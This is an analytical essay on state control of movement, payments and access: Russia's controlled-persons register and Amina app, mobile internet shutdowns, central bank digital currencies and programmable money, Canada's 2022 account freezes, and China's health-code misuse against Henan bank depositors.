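In February 2025, Russia opened a register of foreigners whom the Interior Ministry considers to be in the country illegally. People on it may not drive, marry, travel within Russia, open a bank account or spend more than 30,000 rubles (about $394) a month, according to The Moscow Times' *Migrant Crackdown Leads to 10% Drop in Foreigners Residing in Russia*. They also may not buy vehicles or property or, according to Meduza's *Big Brother beta*, enrol their children in school. Companies that employ or provide services to them risk fines.

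A single entry therefore takes effect at many control points, and the fines give private businesses a reason to check. The effect goes beyond migration control, since someone who can spend only 30,000 rubles a month will struggle to pay a lawyer to contest the entry.

The interior minister, Vladimir Kolokoltsev, said the register held 685,000 names within a month of its launch. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe, many foreigners complained immediately that they had been listed by mistake and that their bank accounts had been blocked. So these financial penalties reached people quickly, unlike the loan and property bans in Russia's military draft register.

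The police also use the register in the street. In August 2026 they detained about 140 foreigners in the Moscow metro using what the ministry called its newest technology for finding people. RFE/RL's *В МВД России отчитались о задержании в московском метро 140 мигрантов* (2026) reported that the ministry had entered the detainees in the register and planned to expel them.

A person can get off the register by registering again, at the migration centre or elsewhere in Russia. Fergana's *Russian Interior Ministry Removes About 160,000 Uzbeks from Controlled Persons Registry* cites an Uzbek diplomat, who said that more than 70,000 of them were removed after settling their legal status. 24.kg's *98,670 Kyrgyzstanis removed from Russian register of controlled persons* gives the Kyrgyz foreign ministry's total for 2025. These figures are a poor measure of how well people can contest an entry, because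 they do not separate mistaken entries from cases where someone complied. Most of the Uzbeks were removed for reasons other than settling their status, including leaving Russia on time.

The number of foreigners in Russia fell from 6.3 million to 5.7 million in the year to January 2026. A ministry official attributed this mainly to a 25% fall in the number of foreign children after Russia began keeping those who could not pass a language exam out of schools. The lawyer Anna Minushkina thought the register was another major factor.

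### Why faults come in clusters

*Moscow Removes 139,236 Foreign Workers From Migration Register Over 'Amina' Geolocation Lapses*, published by Particle.news, reports that the authorities cancelled 139,236 registrations after the app launched. This widely repeated figure would make Amina's silence rule one of the largest automated sanctions in this report, but it remains unconfirmed. Particle.news is an aggregator, and it attributes the number to police materials without identifying a document. The summary also wrongly implies that everyone who loses registration goes on the register of controlled persons.

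An invented example can show how a rule like this catches people who are not hiding. Suppose the app covers 100,000 people, and each phone independently fails to report on 2% of working days. The chance of a phone missing four working days in a row, starting on any given day, is 0.02⁴, or about one in six million. Over 250 working days and 100,000 people, that comes to about four wrongful cancellations a year, so a three-day grace period looks very generous.

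But real faults tend to last, as when a worker drops a phone and cannot afford another until payday. If 1% of the 100,000 have a phone out of action for a working week each year, all 1,000 exceed the limit. This produces only 5,000 silent days, compared with 500,000 in the first case, but 250 times as many cancellations. A designer who knew only the average failure rate would badly underestimate the harm.

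Faults that many phones share are worse. A bad software update or a network outage lasting four working days could stop all 100,000 phones from reporting at once. Fergana's *Moscow and Moscow Region to Require Migrants to Install “Amina” App* describes a notification that asks users whose phones have stopped reporting to confirm their address before the ministry acts. If the notification goes to the phone, it will not reach someone whose phone is broken. Calling the employer, or giving people a few days to appear in person, would catch many of these cases cheaply.

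If the 139,236 figure is right, scattered one-day failures cannot explain it. The total could include people who switched the app off, gave up on it or had a long-lasting fault, as well as some who had gone home.

### From workers to students and relatives

On 1 September 2026, a year after the launch, Russia extended Amina to people who had not come for work. The new groups include adult students, relatives of migrant workers, and private visitors and tourists staying more than 90 days, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *С 1 сентября приложение "Амина" будет обязательным в Москве и Московской области* (2026). The 2025 law had already scheduled an extension to long-stay visitors.

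In October 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, proposed that other regions adopt the app. A commission of the council supported a gradual expansion but named no regions or dates. SecurityLab notes that the government would first need to change the law, which covers only Moscow and its region. CNews' *За геолокацией мигрантов через приложение «Амина» начнут следить за пределами Москвы* (2026) reports that Medvedev had said in September that he wanted to extend biometric registration and control over foreigners' movements to the whole country.

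Officials say the experiment works. Irina Yermilova, who runs the migration centre, told the Moskva agency in *Директор миграционного центра: Приложение «Амина» эффективно работает в Москве* that crimes by foreigners fell 39% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. She credited the measures as a group, including the collection of biometrics at airports. Russia also had fewer foreign residents in that period and was running a broad campaign against illegal migration, so the drop is very weak evidence that the app works.

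The Interior Ministry also wants to control the handset. Deputy minister Igor Zubov said that every migrant who registers on arrival, especially for work or a long stay, will have to buy a phone that holds their electronic profile. "And we will know the location of every migrant," he added, according to Meduza's *Russia plans to require migrants to buy trackable mobile phones*. He said migrants would then be unable to move between cities "uncontrollably". A standard phone would solve the problem of incompatible handsets, but it would still break and run out of battery. The ministry could also use it to detect people crossing a city limit, as well as phones that stop reporting, though Zubov's remarks do not explain what would happen to someone who crossed the limit.

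### Switching off the internet in one place

Russia's mobile internet restrictions use location much more crudely than Amina does. The operator disables mobile data on chosen base stations, and every phone that depends on those stations loses its connection, so the operator does not need to know who a subscriber is. In a milder version, known as whitelist mode, phones can still reach a list of approved sites.

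The shutdowns spread in 2025, particularly around the Victory Day holiday on 9 May and after 1 June, when Ukraine used Russia's mobile network to guide drones in an attack deep inside the country. The government says the shutdowns are meant to stop such drones. In September 2025 it introduced the list of approved sites, which initially had 57 entries, including the state services portal, major banks, a state news agency and the state-backed messenger Max. Mediazona's *Behind the curtain* (2026) traces how the legal basis then widened. In February 2026 parliament approved a bill letting the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, order mobile shutdowns. During the bill's passage, lawmakers changed the FSB's "requests" to "demands" and removed the requirement that there be a security threat.

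In March 2026 mobile internet in central Moscow was down for nearly three weeks. The news outlet The Bell, cited by Mediazona, reported that an FSB department had given operators lists of base stations to disable. People turned to landlines, pagers and paper maps, and many shops could not process mobile payments. Local businesses lost up to 1 billion rubles a day, according to Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026), with couriers, taxis and retailers hit hardest.

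Conditions in the south and near the Ukrainian border were already worse. A teenager in Bryansk told Mediazona that by September most shops there had stopped taking cards. In Rostov-on-Don residents could not order taxis, and drivers waited near open Wi-Fi hotspots to pick up bookings. A man in Krasnodar said a friend was stranded ten kilometres from home after going to the gym and set off on foot in the dark. These services failed because they depended on a connection, not because anyone had decided to refuse these people a payment or a ride. People could fall back on cash, Wi-Fi and ordinary phone calls.

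Russia's emergency restrictions on mobile internet had become routine by summer 2026. In July, only 30.5% of mobile sessions in the Central Federal District, the region around Moscow, ran without restriction, according to an analysis of about a billion sessions by the network-monitoring company Vigo (Aris, 2026, *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent*).

| Area | Unrestricted mobile sessions, July 2026 |
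|---|---|
| Leningrad region | 58.9% |
| Moscow and its region | about 49% |
| St Petersburg | 43.9% |
| Central Federal District | 30.5% |
| Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod regions (31 July) | about 12% |

These are shares of sessions, not people, and someone whose connection keeps failing may start several. But the figures are consistent with data from the operator SberMobile, which found that mobile data use fell 22% nationally in the first half of 2026, and 40% in some regions.

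Site owners have no clear way to get onto the approved list. The ministry does not publish a single register, the lists vary by operator and region, and there is no open application process. A site generally has to keep its servers in Russia and block visitors who hide their internet address. Being on a list does not guarantee access. In late July, Sberbank, the country's largest bank, did not load on any of the four big mobile networks while restrictions were in force.

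The list also gives the government leverage over companies. Mediazona reports that banks that refused to install the FSB's interception equipment were removed from it. Officials then told large internet companies to block customers using VPNs, which disguise a user's location and get around censorship, or risk being removed too. A measure introduced against drones was by then helping to enforce surveillance and censorship.

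In spring 2026 Sergey Anokhin, head of the mobile operator VimpelCom, proposed restoring full access for subscribers whom an operator could confidently identify as human. This would spare ordinary users a lot of trouble, but access would then depend on the person rather than the place. Somebody would have to decide which subscribers qualified, and could use the same software to exclude a particular person.

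The shutdowns may also affect Amina. A phone without mobile data can report its location only when it finds Wi-Fi, so a long outage could make a law-abiding worker look like someone in hiding. The state that orders the shutdowns also penalises people for the gaps in reporting they cause.

### Control as a sign of weakness

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, believes Putin tightened control of the internet because he felt less secure. The campaign intensified in 2025, when recruitment was falling, the war was straining the economy and the government was raising taxes. ISW expects more unpopular decisions, above all compulsory call-ups of reservists, and argues that the Kremlin wants to prevent protest before announcing them. It also notes that the government throttled the messaging app Telegram in February 2026, just as Russian forces lost access to Starlink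 satellite internet. The government could have waited if the September elections had been its only concern.

ISW concludes that drones are more likely a pretext for building a system that can take any part of Russia offline. It accepts that the drone threat is real, since Ukrainian drones do use Russian SIM cards to navigate. But internet shutdown rates differ among the regions that drones threaten, and Mediazona lists shutdowns as far from the front as Omsk and Tyumen. This uneven pattern is decent evidence that something besides drones drives the policy. It is weaker evidence that the government is acting out of fear, because a confident government might also use a war to acquire powers it had long wanted.

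Chatham House also sees the blackouts as a sign of anxiety, and adds that the controls can hurt the government. Pro-state channels lost more of their audience to the Telegram restrictions than opposition outlets, whose readers already knew how to get around censorship. The blackouts also angered people who had taken little interest in politics. So far the authorities have responded to that anger with older methods. They used a 2020 Covid ban on mass gatherings to reject applications for rallies in the Moscow region, and in Perm police detained an 80-year-old protester, who was fined for organising an unauthorised rally.

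## Payments that can be refused, capped or conditioned

Russia enforces its monthly spending cap for foreigners on the register of controlled persons through ordinary banks and roubles. Public worry about state control of money, however, mostly concerns central bank digital currencies (CBDCs), the digital money that a central bank issues for the public or for banks. Some CBDCs have the features that critics fear. But most people in rich countries already pay through systems in which several organisations can refuse a payment, and governments have used those systems to cut people off.

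### One card payment, and who can stop it

When a customer in Rotterdam taps a debit card to buy €40 of groceries, the terminal sends a message to the acquirer, the firm that handles card payments for the shop. The acquirer passes it to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, which uses the card's first digits to find the bank that issued it. That bank checks that the card is valid, that the account holds €40 and that no block applies. Most banks also run a model that estimates the risk of fraud, so prediction-based rules already affect ordinary shopping. The bank's answer returns by the same route within a few seconds, and the money usually moves a day or two later.

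| Party | What it can refuse |
|---|---|
| Shop | Cards in general, or one customer |
| Acquirer | Every card payment to a particular shop |
| Card network | A bank, a type of shop or a whole country |
| Issuing bank | One customer, or one kind of purchase |
| Phone or power company | Everyone in an area, usually by accident |

The customer rarely notices any of these parties. Finance writer Brett Scott's essay *Gentrification of Payments* (2019) contrasts this chain with cash, which needs only a buyer and a seller. A buyer holds a banknote directly, but a bank balance is an entry in a database that the account holder can only ask the bank to change.

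A customer whose payment is refused also learns little about why. The issuing bank sends back a short code, and a common one, "do not honour", gives no reason. The cashier sees only that the payment failed. A card blocked by government order therefore looks the same as one declined for suspected fraud, and the customer has to call the bank to find out which it was.

### Freezes, programmable payments and programmable money

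When a bank freezes an account, the money still belongs to the customer, but the bank will not move any of it. This needs no new technology, since a clerk with a ledger could do it.

A programmable payment is one that software makes or refuses when a condition is met. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Purpose Bound Money (PBM) Technical Whitepaper* (2023) gives daily spending limits and recurring payments as examples. The rule is in software between the customer's app and the bank's ledger, and the money itself is ordinary.

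Each unit of programmable money carries its own rule, which still applies when somebody else receives the money. A government might want to stop Anna from buying train tickets. Freezing her account would stop her from buying anything. A rule on her payments would block the ticket purchase, but she could withdraw cash or send the fare to a friend. If her money were programmed never to pay the railway, the friend could not use it for a ticket either.

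The Singapore paper argues against building money this way because the issuer would have to reprogram every unit in circulation whenever it wanted a new condition. It could instead issue several versions with different rules, but then a dollar that buys only food would no longer be interchangeable with a dollar that buys anything. Alexei Zabotkin, a deputy governor of Russia's central bank, similarly said in Interfax's *Marking, tracking of digital rubles to be considered at later stages* (2023) that heavy restrictions make a unit of money less valuable, though he did not rule them out.

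Governments can impose detailed conditions without programmable money. From 2016 Australia put some welfare recipients on a cashless debit card, which ran on an ordinary payment network and typically held 80% of their benefit. Recipients could not use it to buy alcohol, gamble or withdraw cash. A new government abolished the scheme after the 2022 election. Participants in most trial areas could return to unrestricted payments, but those in the Northern Territory and Cape York moved to another card that still restricts part of their benefit.

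### A voucher that expires

Singapore's alternative, purpose-bound money, temporarily attaches conditions to ordinary digital money using a smart contract, a program that holds and releases money according to fixed rules. The money can be a CBDC, a bank deposit in token form or a stablecoin (a privately issued token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value).

Imagine that a city wants to give 1,000 residents S$20 each to spend at 50 food stalls before 31 December. The scheme would work like this:

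1. The city pays S$20,000 into the smart contract as collateral, and the contract creates 2,000 vouchers worth S$10 each.
2. The city enters the digital wallet addresses of the 50 stalls on a whitelist and sends two vouchers to each resident.
3. A resident, Mei, pays a stall with one voucher. The contract checks that the stall is not on a blacklist, that it is on the whitelist and that the voucher has not expired. It then destroys the voucher and releases S$10 to the stall.
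4. On 1 January the remaining vouchers stop working. If residents have spent 1,700 of them, the city can cancel the other 300 and recover S$3,000.

The stallholder can spend the S$10 on anything, because the conditions end when the wrapper opens. With programmable money, the conditions could have continued to bind the stallholder's suppliers.

Suppose Mei tries to pay a bookshop that is not on the whitelist. In the design the paper describes, the transfer succeeds, but the bookseller receives a voucher that is still wrapped. The bookseller could spend it on lunch at a listed stall, so the vouchers might circulate as a sort of second-rate money. To prevent this, the city could blacklist the bookshop or ban transfers between residents. The paper suggests that a government might ban such transfers for a study grant.

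The city can edit both lists throughout the life of the voucher, so it could remove a stall on Christmas Eve without asking anyone. Blacklisting Mei would stop her from receiving more vouchers but not from spending those she already has, because the contract checks only the recipient against the blacklist. The paper notes that designers can add conditions at the same step, and checking the sender too would be easy.

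The paper also proposes a privacy safeguard. One organisation would issue the money and another would write the conditions, so neither would see both who holds the money and how they spend it. A separate registry could confirm that a payer has permission without learning the amount or the recipient. This would protect privacy quite well, unless one government controlled all the organisations, in which case it could combine their records. It would not prevent exclusion, because a registry that "only informs if a party is authorised or not" can still report that a payer is not authorised.

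Part of this design is already in use. *Future of Payments*, a page from the Singaporean bank DBS, describes work with a government technology team on vouchers of this kind, which pay merchants instantly. A proposed standard published by Ethereum Improvement Proposals recommends that every voucher have an expiry time, which its creator can set to infinity. Vouchers are old and often useful, and shops that wait weeks for reimbursement have good reason to prefer this version. The risk comes from extending this design to wages or pensions, which people cannot replace with other money.

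### Four digital currencies in late 2026

| Currency | Status | Conditions used so far | Position on programmable money | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's e-CNY | Pilots from 2019, new framework from January 2026 | Gifts with expiry dates, conditional payments | Central bank allows smart contracts | 99.67 million transactions in September 2026 |
| Digital rouble | Public launch in September 2026 | Monthly top-up limit | Left open | About 306,000 wallets after two months |
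| India's e-rupee | Retail pilot since December 2022 | Loans for farm supplies only | Central bank promotes it | Under 0.03% of the value of cash, March 2025 |
| Digital euro | Not yet issued | None | Draft law forbids it | None |

China's e-CNY is by far the largest central bank digital currency. By the end of September 2026 it had handled 4.3 billion transactions worth about 31 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China upgrades digital yuan system to expand payment, smart contract services* (2026). In September the value of transactions rose 123% from a year earlier, but the number rose only 12%. The average transaction that month was almost 19,000 yuan, or about $2,800, so most of the value cannot have come from everyday shopping.

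Caixin Global (2026) counted 230 million personal wallets at the end of 2025. Even if these wallets had made every September transaction, they would have averaged fewer than one payment each every two months. China's central bank recorded about 1.2 trillion online payments in 2023 through firms such as Alipay and WeChat Pay, or roughly 100 billion a month, which is about a thousand times the e-CNY's monthly count.

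The Human Rights Foundation's *China CBDC Tracker*, compiled by a group that campaigns against central bank digital currencies, cites 2024 reports that government employees paid in e-CNY moved their salaries to ordinary bank accounts. One complained that the money earned no interest and that few places accepted it.

In January 2026 China began to address the first complaint. Banks now pay interest on e-CNY balances, deposit insurance covers wallets opened under a real name (Caixin Global (2025)), and the balances count as the banks' own deposit liabilities. These changes make the e-CNY more like the bank accounts it was supposed to supplement. Lu Lei, a deputy governor of the central bank, calls this a move from digital cash to "digital deposit money" in China Daily's *Advancing from digital cash to digital deposit money* (2026). Bloomberg's *China to Pay Interest on Digital Yuan in Bid to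 Boost Adoption* (2025) describes it as a new attempt to win users after about a decade of work.

China has already issued e-CNY with conditions. In October 2020 Shenzhen gave 50,000 lottery winners 200 yuan each, which they could spend only at participating shops in one district within about a week. The central bank's 2021 white paper on the e-CNY permits smart contracts as long as they do not impair the currency's function as money. The framework it launched in October 2026 is meant to make contracts execute automatically once their conditions are met, and the new central platform has "intelligent" risk controls, according to China.org.cn's *China rüstet die Infrastruktur für e-CNY auf* (2026). Making salaries expire would be a much larger step than making gifts expire, but it would be a change of policy, since the technology would be much the same.

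Since 1 September 2026 Russians have been able to open voluntary digital rouble accounts directly on the central bank's platform and use them through their usual banking apps. Meduza's *Russia's 'digital ruble' goes live on September 1. Here's what we know* explains that the accounts can be used for purchases and transfers but not for loans or interest-bearing deposits, and that a person can add up to 300,000 roubles a month.

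Few Russians have chosen to use the digital rouble. Lenta.ru's *Россияне не заинтересовались цифровым рублем* (2026) reports 290,000 personal wallets and about 16,000 business wallets after two months. Infox.ru's *Цифровой рубль провалился* (2026) reports 235,000 operations, fewer than one per wallet. According to ПРАЙМ's *Россияне совершили более 15 тысяч операций цифровыми рублями* (2026), the central bank counted only about 15,000 payments in the third quarter, worth 10 million roubles in total. The 235,000 operations cover a longer period and probably include top-ups and transfers. Cards, by contrast, make up 58% of Russians' purchase payments, according to Sostav.ru's *На банковские карты приходится 58% всех операций по оплате покупок россиян* (2026).

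Russia has not promised to keep the digital rouble free of conditions. In 2023 Zabotkin left the marking of roubles for particular uses to a later stage. Smart contracts and offline payments had not yet been introduced in November 2026, according to Izvestia's *Интерес, но* (2026). The central bank's technical standard for the digital rouble platform already includes a procedure for suspending, restoring or ending access to an account, which gives the bank a way to exclude a user.

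India has been the most open about wanting conditions. In a 2022 concept note, the Reserve Bank of India suggested that banks could program farm loans to pay only for farm supplies, and raised the possibility of tokens that expire to encourage spending. It also warned that such features could damage the rupee's basic function as a currency. In February 2024 the Reserve Bank said that it would add programmability to the retail pilot and that issuers could limit when or where the money worked.

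The best-known Indian trial was meant to help tenant farmers borrow. The State Bank of India lent tenants in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh e-rupees that could be spent only on farm inputs. Tenants often cannot borrow because they have no land title to offer as security, but a lender that knows where the money will go may accept the risk. At the end of March 2025, e-rupees in circulation were worth about 10 billion rupees, compared with about 37 trillion rupees in cash.

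The digital euro has the clearest legal limit on programmability. The European Commission's 2023 proposal bars it from being programmable money, defined as units whose built-in logic limits their interchangeability, but allows conditional payments that payer and payee have agreed. Ledger Insights reported that Fabio Panetta, then on the board of the European Central Bank (ECB), had argued that programmable central bank money would really be a voucher. In October 2025 the ECB planned a pilot for mid-2027 and a possible launch in 2029, if lawmakers adopted the regulation in 2026.

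The proposal still permits a cap on how many digital euros each person can hold. The ECB would set one because large transfers out of bank accounts could leave banks short of funds, and it has studied limits of up to €3,000. The cap would apply to everyone, but enforcing it would require the system to know what each person holds across all their digital euro accounts.

### Why central banks want to trace payments

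Central banks mainly justify these controls with the same reasons as other financial regulators: money laundering, terrorist finance, tax evasion and fraud. The Chinese white paper promises "managed anonymity", under which small payments stay private while the authorities can trace large ones. A person can open the lowest grade of wallet with only a phone number, but its balance and payments have low limits. The paper also says the central bank will not pass data to other government agencies unless the law provides for it. That promise is weak because the party controls the legislature.

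Russia's central bank and its financial intelligence agency, Rosfinmonitoring, can see every digital-rouble transaction. Gateway to Russia's *Digital ruble* (2026) explains that each digital rouble has its own number, so the money can be traced, and gives the example of a company that receives funds from the state budget. Tracking public money to catch corrupt contractors is reasonable, but the same platform also records a pensioner's grocery bill, which involves no such public interest.

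Central banks have a point that a fully anonymous digital currency would make it easier for criminals to move large sums than cash does. A million euros in €50 notes weighs about 18 kilograms and takes time and a vehicle to move, while someone could send the same sum digitally anywhere in seconds. That argument is much weaker for a €10 payment. Blind signatures and some offline designs can hide the payer in small payments, so central banks could limit tracing to large transfers.

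### Canada, February 2022

In late January 2022 truck drivers and other opponents of Covid rules occupied the centre of Ottawa, and protesters blocked several border crossings. On 14 February the federal government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time. An order the next day required banks, insurers, crowdfunding platforms and others to stop dealing with anyone taking part, directly or indirectly, in the banned gatherings.

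The police gave banks names, but banks also had to check whether any other customers fell under the order. They could freeze accounts without a court order or warning to the customer, who could not sue a bank that had acted in good faith. The Public Order Emergency Commission, the official inquiry led by Justice Paul Rouleau, later found that about 280 accounts holding about C$8 million had been frozen. Some were joint accounts, so spouses could lose access too.

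Banks began to unfreeze accounts around 21 February, once the police had cleared Ottawa, and the government revoked the emergency on 23 February. Most people were therefore locked out for less than a week, but that is long enough to miss a mortgage payment. The order contained no procedure for getting an account released.

The commission reported in February 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold for an emergency, though Rouleau reached that conclusion reluctantly. He criticised the lack of any way for people to have their accounts unfrozen once they had stopped protesting. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the threshold had not been met and that invoking the Act had been unreasonable. He also ruled that the ban on gatherings breached freedom of expression, and that the financial order breached the protection against unreasonable search because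 it made banks hand over customers' information without an adequate standard. The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal in January 2026.

The Canadian case supports both sides of the argument about durability. Banks froze accounts within days of the order, using existing software and no CBDC. But the government gave up the power after nine days, and independent judges later ruled against its use. The first ruling came 23 months after the freezes, so it could constrain future governments but was too late to help anyone who needed to buy food while their account was frozen.

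### Sanctions and everyday payments

A state can also disrupt the payments of people who live under another government. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, citing its investigations of American and Israeli personnel. By the end of that year the United States had sanctioned eight of the court's judges and three of its prosecutors. American companies, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, may not provide services to people on the sanctions list.

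Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, told *Le Monde* that companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. Some European banks also refused to do business with sanctioned people, although American law did not directly bind the banks. The Canadian judge Kimberly Prost said she had lost her credit cards. No European court had found either judge guilty of anything, and neither could challenge an American listing in a European court.

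This is why a European CBDC might protect people from exclusion. In early 2025 the ECB said that 13 of the 20 countries then using the euro relied entirely on international card schemes for card payments. If Guillou could pay a French hotel in digital euros, he would not need an American network to make the payment. He would still depend on European institutions, so the benefit would be greatest for people whose own government supports them.

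Private firms can also exclude people without a government order. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had begun to publish leaked American diplomatic cables. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Visa's local partner to resume processing the donations.

### Private digital dollars

Some people hold stablecoins partly to avoid depending on a bank. The US GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025 and is due to take effect by January 2027, requires issuers to be able to block, freeze and reject illegal transactions. They must also be technically able to carry out lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy tokens, or to prevent their transfer. Frozen tokens stay in the holder's personal wallet, but the issuer's smart contract blocks their transfer. Tether, the largest issuer, froze tokens at the request of police before the law passed.

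In January 2025, six months before the Act, Trump barred federal agencies from creating a CBDC, partly on the ground that it would threaten privacy. The United States has therefore rejected a public digital dollar while requiring private ones to have the power of refusal that people fear in a public one. Unlike the Canadian order, the Act includes a safeguard requiring a lawful order to identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity and to be open to judicial or administrative review.

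### CBDCs or the disappearance of cash

The case against CBDCs is strongest where the state runs the whole system. Meduza argues that the digital rouble moves the monitoring of payments from banks entirely to the state, which could also tag child benefits so that they buy only certain things. To cut off a million people through commercial banks, a government has to instruct hundreds of firms, some of which may delay, leak or make mistakes, whereas on a central platform it can change the register once. Programmable money would also block the workaround Anna used when she sent her fare to a friend.

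In his essay, Brett Scott argues that any digital payment lets an intermediary, whether a bank or the state, watch, block or freeze it. He thinks governments and card companies are pushing people away from cash. As people use less cash, shops stop accepting it and banks close cash machines, which makes cash harder to use for those who still depend on it. By this argument, a CBDC adds one more intermediary to a system that already has many.

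The record so far supports Scott's view. Canada froze accounts, Russia blocked the accounts of listed migrants and the United States cut off judges, all without a CBDC. Russia's non-cash payments reached 88.5% of retail turnover in the third quarter of 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's *Доля безналичных платежей в розничном обороте выросла в третьем квартале* (2026), while the digital rouble's share was negligible. Someone in Russia who can pay only in cash is already locked out of much ordinary commerce. In the euro area, people still used cash for 52% of purchases in shops in 2024, according to the ECB, so someone whose account was frozen there would have a much easier time.

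Nigeria's central bank launched a digital currency, the eNaira, in 2021. In late 2022 it announced that it would replace the main banknotes. It also limited cash withdrawals and issued too few new notes. By February 2023 people were queuing for hours at cash machines, and protesters attacked banks. Ordinary bank transfers often failed under the load, and few people used the eNaira even then. In March the Supreme Court ordered that the old notes stay valid until the end of the year.

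The loss of cash, rather than the CBDC, did most of the harm in Nigeria. A CBDC could do great harm if a government paid wages and benefits only in that currency, attached conditions to them and let cash disappear. None of the four currencies is close to that in late 2026, although Russia and India have kept open the option of attaching conditions. An enforceable right to pay in cash would protect people against a frozen bank account as well as a frozen CBDC wallet. A ban on programmable money, by contrast, would not have helped the Canadian protesters or the judges in The Hague.

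## Entry to buildings, stations and districts

A person with a frozen bank account can still walk into a station, a market or a friend's block of flats, unless software also controls the door. Hotels and offices have used software-controlled doors for decades with little harm. Between 2020 and 2022 China placed a similar check at the entrance to most public places, and five people in one city used it to hinder a protest by bank customers. In Xinjiang and Hebron, police and soldiers have used entry checks to sort whole populations.

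### How a door decides

An entry system usually identifies people by a code, a card or a face.

| Identifier | Can the holder lend it? | Can the holder replace it after a theft? | Can the system read it without the holder's help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, typed or shown on a phone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Card | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Face | No | No | Yes |

Face recognition software finds a face in a camera image and converts it into a list of several hundred numbers. Two pictures of the same person should produce similar lists. The software compares the new list with a stored one and accepts the match if the similarity passes a threshold the operator has chosen. A stricter threshold keeps out more strangers but also locks out more residents.

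In a one-to-one facial recognition check, the person claims an identity, for example by presenting an identity card, and the software compares their face with the one on record for that card. This is hard to do without the person noticing. A one-to-many search compares the face with every face in a database, so it can identify a passer-by who has presented nothing, and each additional face in the database is another chance to pick the wrong person. China's current rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), define the two separately.

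A lock can check a person's access itself or rely on a central server. A typical hotel card carries a room code and an expiry date, which the lock reads without contacting a server, so the front desk cannot cancel a lost card remotely. Other doors send each request to a central server, which lets the operator shut out one person within seconds and keep a record of every attempt. Many office buildings compromise by storing a copy of the access list at each door. The door keeps working when the network fails, but changes to the list may arrive late, as happened with the copies of Russia's draft register that border guards use.

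A central server also allows specific rules. Beijing Daily's *自动关联订单验证，“碰一碰”就开门* (2026) describes a system for food couriers in 15 housing compounds in Beijing. A courier registers once under a real name and then taps a phone on a reader at the gate, which opens only if the courier has a current order for that compound. The courier can then open the door of the right building for 20 minutes, while the system logs the courier's route and every door opened. Couriers used to argue with guards or wait for customers to answer the phone, so the system is an improvement for everyone. It also closely resembles the electronic card in Deleuze's essay, which might open a barrier only at certain hours.

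The designer must also decide what the door does when the system fails. A magnetic lock needs current to stay shut, so it opens in a power cut. Some other locks need current to open, so they stay shut. Fire rules in most countries require that people inside a building can always get out, so ordinary entry systems are much better at keeping people out than at keeping them in.

### China's health code

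The health code was a set of phone apps, mostly inside the payment apps Alipay and WeChat, that gave each person a colour. Most cities had their own version alongside the national one. Users entered their name, identity number and symptoms, and the authorities added travel records, test results and the names of people who had been near a confirmed case.

Green allowed a person into shops, offices, stations and trains. Red meant the person had the virus or had been in close contact with someone who did. It normally required 14 days of quarantine and barred the person from public places and transport. Yellow was an intermediate warning, with rules that varied from city to city.

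At the entrance to a supermarket, for instance, a customer scanned a poster with a code for that shop, and the app displayed the customer's colour for a guard to check. The scan also recorded the visit. If another customer later tested positive, officials could find everyone who had scanned the same poster at about the same time and turn their codes yellow or red, so each check supplied data for later ones. A confirmed patient's red code followed a list-based rule, but a red code for someone who had eaten in the same restaurant was closer to a prediction of infection.

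The health code was useful against an infectious disease because it let a city isolate some people instead of confining everyone. From the start, it could also be used for other purposes. When New York Times reporters examined the Alipay version in early 2020, they found that it sent users' locations to a server under a label that referred to the police.

When the system broke down, guards could not see people's colours and had no reason to let them in. The app in Xi'an crashed in December 2021 and again two weeks later, during a lockdown, and the city suspended the head of its data bureau. The government had created a limited fallback in late 2020, when it told local authorities to accept paper certificates or registration with an identity card from old people without smartphones.

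### Red codes for bank customers

On 18 April 2022 four rural banks in Henan, a province in central China, shut their online services, supposedly for an upgrade. They then also refused withdrawals at the counter, and said they were cooperating with a police investigation into a financial crime involving a shareholder. The banks had attracted customers from all over the country, allegedly by offering much higher interest than the big state banks. Some savers had deposited millions of yuan. Hundreds travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money from the banking regulator.

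In June the depositors' health codes turned red. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* describes a woman in Zhengzhou who got a red code on 14 June, along with four relatives under the same household registration. All five codes turned green again that day, after heavy press coverage. A depositor in Qingdao scanned a Zhengzhou code from home on 11 June, before a planned trip, and got a red result. A week later her Qingdao code turned red too, although she had not left the city.

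Zhengzhou's disciplinary authorities reported on 22 June that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. Of these, 446 had scanned a code after arriving in Henan, and the other 871 were not in the province. Officials had arranged for depositors' codes to turn red when they scanned a Henan code, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. People can scan a picture of such a code anywhere, which is probably how the 871 outside the province got red codes.

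Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin made the decision without authorisation. Feng ran the "social control" department of the city's epidemic command centre, and Zhang was the deputy head. Feng was also a senior member of the party commission that oversees the city's police and courts, and Zhang led the city's Communist Youth League, so neither had a mainly medical job. They passed the order to Zhao Yong and Chen Chong, officials who dealt with social stability and the health code, and to Yang Yaohuan, deputy manager of a city data company.

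Feng lost all party and government posts. Zhang received a serious party warning and a demotion. Chen received a serious demerit, a formal mark on an employee's record, and Zhao and Yang received ordinary demerits. The authorities called the affair a typical abuse of power. They did not explain how the officials had obtained the names of the banks' customers. The lawyer Chen Zhi told Sixth Tone that the punishments were internal party discipline and did not settle the question of legal liability.

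Five people had restricted the movements of 1,317 others, more than 260 each. They needed a list of bank customers and access to the health register. Everything else was already in place, including the posters, the phones and a guard at nearly every entrance in the country. The guards did not have to agree with the plan or even know about it. The crews in Lessig's missile silos understood the order they might refuse, but a guard who saw a red code had every reason to think the person was infectious.

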